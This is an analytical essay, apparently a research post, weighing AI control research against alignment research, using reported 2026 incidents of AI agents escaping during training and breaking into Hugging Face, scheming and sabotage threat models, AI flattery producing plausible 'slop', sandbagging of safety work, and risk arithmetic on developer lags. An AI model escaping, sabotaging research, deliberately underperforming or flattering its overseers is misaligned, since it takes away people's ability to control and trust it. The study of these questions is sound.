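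Greenblatt can point to how much people learned by investigating. Anthropic's break-ins came to light because it searched its own records. Public alarm about Hugging Face revived in late August, according to Platformer, after METR and Redwood researchers had published what they found in OpenAI's transcripts. The October disclosure also shows that a company may report a failure that hurt nobody outside the company, and that officials may use it. California's complaint lists it among the reasons for the suit, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Still, Anthropic searched its records only because the attack on Hugging Face had become public, so the visible accident and the search both contributed to the discovery.

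This evidence doesn't show which of them is right. As far as anyone knows, the agents were trying to pass tests and had no plan to gain power. Greenblatt had acknowledged that an AI might cause damage without such a plan. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about the hidden sabotage that worries him most, and a successful case would stay hidden and not appear in the table. The table also includes nothing that killed people on the scale that changed aviation.

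It is also too early to say whether the response has made anyone safer. OpenAI delayed some training runs. It also delayed the release of its Astra model, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, but has since released it. California alleges that another agent escaped during training on 20 September, and that OpenAI noticed within minutes but the run continued for two more hours. In mid-September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slowdown. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) lists Sam Altman and Elon Musk among his supporters. President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang were among those who resisted, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

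Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* reports that one congressional sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act cited the attack as a reason for the bill. But the attack did not inspire the whole legislative effort. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) traces the FRONTIER Act to a package that its sponsors had published in draft on 4 June.

A warning can also lead to the wrong response. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for a halt to superintelligence, notes that governments did not ban the riskiest research on viruses even though a laboratory leak may have caused COVID-19. It predicts that any AI disaster people survive will involve a fairly weak AI, and that companies may then argue that the remedy is a smarter one. If so, *e* in the formula is small, and control would remove few useful warnings.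 The page also urges people to prepare policies now instead of waiting for a disaster, which would make warnings of either kind more useful.

### What a duty to disclose would change

If companies had to publish the attempts they stop, the public could learn from them without anyone being hurt. At present, companies mostly decide for themselves whether to publish. OpenAI set up a voluntary system in September, after disclosures it described as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Any employee can flag a case, and the company then decides whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the target times as six business days for simple cases and twelve for those that need some investigation. Complex cases have no deadline, and OpenAI says the attack on Hugging Face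 would have been one.

The legal duties also have gaps. The European code that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents does not clearly count as either. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act comes closer to what Kulveit's argument requires. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the bill would give developers of the most capable models seven days to tell the US Department of Commerce about a model that tried to evade oversight or resist shutdown. The department would have to inform leaders in Congress of the most serious cases within 48 hours. The bill would therefore inform officials outside the company, but not the public.

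A strong duty to report incidents would settle much of the dispute about who learns of them. Kulveit could no longer assume that companies would hide the incidents they catch, and Greenblatt's claim that control produces useful evidence would become more convincing. But companies can report only what they find, and a law that punishes them for what they report without requiring them to search gives them a reason to look less. A reporting duty therefore needs a monitoring duty as well. Control research would then supply much of the evidence that the public sees.

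Even with disclosure, a written account may not move people as an accident does. The response to the Mythos disclosure suggests that it often can't, at least when the account is part of a long technical document. Frequent reports of harmless attempts might even get people used to them.

It also wouldn't settle whether to rely on the lab or on outsiders to catch misalignment. Staff decide which events look like misalignment and how serious they are, and if they have come to see things as their models do, they may sincerely report that nothing is wrong. Under OpenAI's system, the people who judge a flagged case work for the company. Outsiders with direct access to the records would be a better safeguard against this kind of error, provided they don't rely on the same models to interpret them.

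## How much of the risk lies in the early internal period

Even perfect containment of the first scheming models might leave most of the danger in place. In January 2025 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that scheming by early transformative AI is a small part of the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. He expects people to lose control of a later, stronger AI, after safety research that looked right turns out to be wrong. If he is right, control researchers are working on the wrong stage. Whether he is right depends partly on numbers that nobody has, but it is possible to work out which numbers matter most.

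### Safety research that looks right

In Wentworth's basic model, a company first builds early transformative AI, with roughly human ability, and someone later builds superintelligence, which far exceeds people at nearly everything. Wentworth expects a superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower people unless researchers first solve some hard technical problems that nobody currently knows how to solve. Advocates of control hope that the early AI will help solve them. The early AI could therefore bring about a catastrophe without attacking anyone, by producing a wrong solution that people believe.

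In the scenario Wentworth considers typical, the company's safety team asks the early AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but isn't. The team can't test the proposal on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, and it has little intuition for the problem because it has spent its time on current models. It accepts the proposal, the company speeds up the AI's self-improvement, and nobody notices the mistake until it is too late.

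Wentworth compares this to an AI-generated picture of baby peacocks, which shows pretty little birds with fanned-out tails. Real chicks look nothing like that, but someone who has never seen one can't tell the picture is wrong until somebody checks it against a real chick, and nobody can check ideas about a superintelligence that way before building one.

Managers may want reassurance more than an answer, or the AI may flatter the researchers by finding clever arguments for ideas they already like. Asking the AI to criticise its own proposal may not help, because it is easier to find arguments that sound good to a particular group of researchers than to solve the problem. Proof that the AI isn't scheming wouldn't help either, since an honest AI can be wrong.

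An AI's success in mathematics may not carry over to alignment. People and computers can check a proof, but where checking is hard, Wentworth argues, training rewards whatever appeals to the people who grade the answers. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes watching a model resolve one long-standing mathematical question after another. His forecast for alignment gives Wentworth's argument some support. He expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to make it safe to speed up the development of new models as much as AI might allow.

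Wentworth thinks 2% to 20% is a sensible range for the chance that an early AI schemes successfully. This is a small share of the total risk only because Wentworth expects much more danger later. The argument still holds with more stages, since each generation of AI then has to solve the safety problems of the next, and one wrong answer may be enough to cause catastrophe.

In this argument, the decisive mistake still happens inside a developer, when the company's own team accepts the wrong answer and the company builds the stronger AI. But because the team has misjudged an honest proposal, it needs a better understanding of the problem or more time. Secure weights and good monitors address a different problem, which is a model working against the company.

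### Where Wentworth and Shlegeris differ

Shlegeris called this a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but a very unconvincing reason to give control less than about 20% of all safety research effort. He thinks that stopping early schemers from escaping or massively sabotaging research is robustly good, and that sceptics bear some of the burden of showing that such schemers aren't a problem. He acknowledged that he had never justified in detail a numerical estimate of the problem's importance.

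Their positions overlap because control, as Shlegeris defines it, includes getting useful research out of an AI that may be sabotaging it, and sabotaged safety research would make the second stage more dangerous. In the discussion, Lifland suggested that a schemer would be more likely to hold back on safety research than on making AI more capable, where clear scores make poor effort harder to hide. Another participant wasn't convinced, because a superintelligence might wipe out the earlier AIs along with the people, giving a schemer a reason to slow capabilities research too. If Lifland is right, control reduces the risk in both stages, although it does nothing about honest mistakes.

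The same participant objected that companies would use controlled AIs to speed up work on superintelligence at least as much as work on safety, so safety research would never catch up. Shlegeris replied that this is an argument against almost anything that gives developers more options, but accepted that it could still be correct. The participant wanted advocates of control to also call for a pause on superintelligence. One defender of control described an alternative in which developers first build AIs that are trustworthy and capable enough to replace all human safety researchers, but are not superintelligent. This depends on companies being willing to stop there long enough for those AIs to do the safety research.

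About eight months after the exchange, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their real disagreement but had not debated it. Wentworth expects scheming by early transformative AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Their exchange therefore does little to help estimate the risk in the first stage.

### Two stages in numbers

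One commenter made up some figures for Wentworth's model to see what would follow. Humanity has to get through both stages, so

chance of survival = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

where *p*₁ is the risk of catastrophe in the first stage and *p*₂ the risk in the second. The commenter set *p*₁ at 10% and *p*₂ at 99%, which gives 0.9 × 0.01, or a 0.9% chance of survival. The commenter then assumed that a billion dollars spent on control would halve *p*₁, and that the same sum spent on alignment would cut *p*₂ to 98%. Control raises the chance of survival to 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.95%. Alignment raises it to 0.9 × 0.02, or 1.8%.

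The money spent on alignment does 18 times as much good as the money spent on control. The commenter still concluded that both are well worth a billion dollars, because even a twentieth of a percentage point is worth a great deal when the whole future is at stake. On that reading, the model supports alignment research without giving much reason to reject control.

The ranking can change if the second stage is less dangerous. With *p*₂ at 20%, the chance of survival starts at 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Halving *p*₁ raises it to 76%, while cutting *p*₂ by one percentage point raises it only to 72.9%, so control now improves the chance of survival by more than four times as much.

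However, cutting the risk by one point is a much smaller achievement at 20% than at 99%. The commenter assumed that a billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of getting through any stage. A cut from 99% to 98% does this, since the odds of survival rise from 1:99 to 2:98. If *p*₂ is 20%, doubling the odds would cut it to about 11%, and alignment would again come out ahead.

| What the money buys | Survival if *p*₂ starts at 99% | Survival if *p*₂ starts at 20% |
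|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9% | 72% |
| Half the first-stage risk | 0.95% | 76% |
| One percentage point off the second-stage risk | 1.8% | 72.9% |
| Double the odds of getting through the second stage | 1.8% | 80% |

If the same amount of money would double the odds of getting through either stage safely, it always does more good at the riskier one. Control then deserves priority only if the first stage is more dangerous or if progress on control is considerably cheaper. Greenblatt and Shlegeris argue something close to the second condition when they say that control needs no fundamental breakthrough.

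The second-stage risk also determines how much of the total risk comes from the early period. With *p*₂ at 99%, the overall risk is 99.1%, and the first stage accounts for 10 percentage points, or about a tenth of it. With *p*₂ at 20%, the overall risk is 28%, and the first stage accounts for more than a third. Two people who agree on the danger from early schemers can therefore disagree about whether it is a small share of the total, because they hold different views of *p*₂.

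The formula also treats the stages as separate, which they may not be. If sabotage by early schemers contributed just one percentage point of the 99%, control that halved *p*₁ and prevented that sabotage would raise the chance of survival to 0.95 × 0.02, or 1.9%. That is slightly higher than the chance with alignment, even on Wentworth's pessimistic view of superintelligence.

### Five developers instead of one

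So far the arithmetic has involved a single developer. As an illustration, take five that each build early transformative AI, and give each an independent 5% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe with it. The total risk is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

If one developer halves its own risk, the total falls to 20.6%. If that developer eliminates its risk, the total is still 18.5%. If all five halve theirs, the total is 11.9%. If four halve their risk but the fifth hurries to catch up and accepts a 20% risk, the total rises to 27.7%, which is higher than if none of them had changed their risk.

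The risks are unlikely to be fully independent, because developers use similar methods and may share blind spots. In the extreme case, all five developers would fail under the same conditions, and the total risk would be only 5%. But one developer's improvement would then not reduce the total, because the other four would still fail under those conditions.

A leading developer could also lower its rivals' risk by publishing its safety methods or helping rivals apply them. If this halved every developer's risk, the total would be 11.9%. The leader might also reach the decisive point so early that the other four never get there. Only the leader's 5% would then count, so the number of developers to include in the total depends on timing.

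### Whether others catch up first

Let *D* be the time from when the developer starts using a sufficiently capable AI internally until that use produces an irreversible result, such as a takeover or a misaligned successor that nobody will manage to remove. Let *L* be the delay before others have equal capability. If *D* is shorter than *L*, the outcome depends on what happens in the internal period, but if *D* is longer, it can also depend on what other organisations do.

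The following figures are illustrations, with *L* between 6 and 12 months.

| *D* | What happens before the result is irreversible |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Nobody else reaches the same capability, and the leader is still 3 to 9 months ahead |
| 9 months | Others catch up only if *L* is under 9 months |
| 36 months | Others have the same capability for the last 24 to 30 months |

Recent estimates put open models roughly three to eight months behind the best closed ones, and *L* should also include any months of internal use before release. *L* may be shorter for rival companies with closed models. Some evidence comes from Microsoft's test of its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's own data. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the model scored about as well as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling in July. On this one measure Microsoft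 was some months behind, though it may have had the model for a while before announcing the score.

*D* makes little difference to how much the leader's safeguards reduce the total risk. With the five developers above, halving the leader's risk lowers the total from 5% to 2.5% if *D* is short, and from 22.6% to 20.6% if *D* is long. The reduction is 2 to 2.5 percentage points either way, but the remaining risk is about eight times as large when *D* is long. A developer can therefore justify investing in control without knowing *D*, but anyone who thinks the leader's security would be enough has to believe that *D* is short. These calculations exclude gradual disempowerment.

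### How fast research is speeding up

Nobody can measure *D* directly. The pace of research inside developers matters because faster research could let a misaligned AI reach a powerful successor sooner. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best outside evidence of that pace. METR's researchers studied internal data and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes the main measurement, which is that Anthropic's index of benchmark scores has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

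METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this number very uncertain. So far AI mostly assists people. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. That suggests *D* has not become very short yet.

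Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model gave much higher figures, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because one person's speed is not the same as the company's. In July, METR (2026) had been similarly cautious about Anthropic's figures for lines of code.

The benchmark figure may overstate real progress because the index covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also says that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses industry-wide data, dates an earlier acceleration of about 90% to April 2024, close to the start of METR's comparison period. If Anthropic followed the industry, its pace was already fast before the recent doubling.

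Some of the progress may reflect what developers choose to train for. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures accelerated around the time that developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The fourth, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, shows steady growth. Naam similarly argues that benchmarks in general favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong over the messier tasks of real work. A misaligned AI trying to steer a research programme would face many of these messier tasks, so *D* could remain long even while benchmark scores rise quickly.

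The pace may also increase further. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind several times about individual bottlenecks and isn't confident in its conclusion. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away. He also reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Company accounts haven't been reliable either. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration.

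### OpenAI's record and Anthropic's threshold

OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, or token. OpenAI measures how well its models predict text they haven't trained on, in this case its own code. The measure is the average loss,

loss = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

where *n* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th correct token. A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and its models began to produce major mathematical results at about 0.76. With natural logarithms, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

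OpenAI's loss fell much more steeply in 2026 than before, but this can't be compared directly with Anthropic's doubling. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the company made most of its progress through other kinds of training. Almost any improvement after that would look steep. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI concedes that it had little test data.

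OpenAI attributes its acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, whereas METR attributes most of Anthropic's to AI. But OpenAI also says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. He accepts that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, and that these take time and computing power however good the ideas are.

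Anthropic's safety policy has a formal threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* says applies when the company observes or expects a doubling of the reference pace of progress. In a filing on 2 November, ahead of its stock market listing, Anthropic said it might meet the threshold imminently. On 10 November it said it should treat the threshold as met, based on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said that, from her reading of METR's report and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

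Anthropic's statement is a forecast, so it does not add another measurement of *D*. It does show that the company takes the possibility of a short *D* seriously enough to apply its own rules early. The company may have to apply them early because its measurements arrive late. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports a warning in the filing that the company might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it has happened.

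### What faster progress does to a lag

When research speeds up, a lag of the same number of months becomes a larger gap in capability. If the leader works at *s* times its old pace, a rival that is *L* months behind lacks what would once have been

*s* × *L*

months of progress. At twice the old pace, a lag of six months is equivalent to a year of earlier progress, and a lag of twelve months to two years. Over METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3, a six-month lag is equivalent to between about 8 and 18 months. Open models could therefore stay exactly four months behind while becoming less and less of a match for the best closed ones.

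Faster research also shortens *D*. If an irreversible result would have taken 36 months at the old pace, doubling the speed of every step cuts that to 18 months, which is still longer than a 12-month lag. Research would have to go three times as fast to bring *D* down to 12 months, and six times as fast to bring it down to 6. The present evidence therefore strengthens the case for concentrating on the leading developer, but a doubling is not enough to establish that case unless *D* was already fairly short.

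*D* is unlikely to shrink in proportion to the speedup in research, however, because an AI may also need to win over staff, obtain more computing power or wait for people to deploy its successor, and better algorithms don't shorten those steps as much. *L* may also change, since rivals can speed up with their own AI systems or learn from what the leader publishes. McCandlish said one reason for redacting METR's report was that the details could be a roadmap for others to go faster.

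### The chance that the model is misaligned

None of these measurements shows how likely a model is to be misaligned. Without that probability, a short *D* means only that an irreversible result could come quickly. Suppose *D* is short and a developer would miss half of all misaligned models. The risk from each model capable of automating research is then 1% if 2% of such models are misaligned, and 20% if 40% are. Knowing whether research goes twice or three times as fast would not narrow that range. The probability of misalignment is also much of what Wentworth and Shlegeris left unresolved.

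METR studied the danger from misaligned agents separately in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risk of rogue deployments at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A company could do well or badly in such an assessment whether its research was slow or had doubled in speed.

The chance of misalignment may also become harder to estimate as *D* gets shorter. Pachocki expects a further fall in loss to make today's main methods of checking alignment less reliable. He also expects models to become more aware of when developers are testing or training them. He proposes that developers agree not to pass a limit, defined partly by loss, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. Such a limit would lengthen *D* and give a safety team more time to discover that a plausible answer was wrong.
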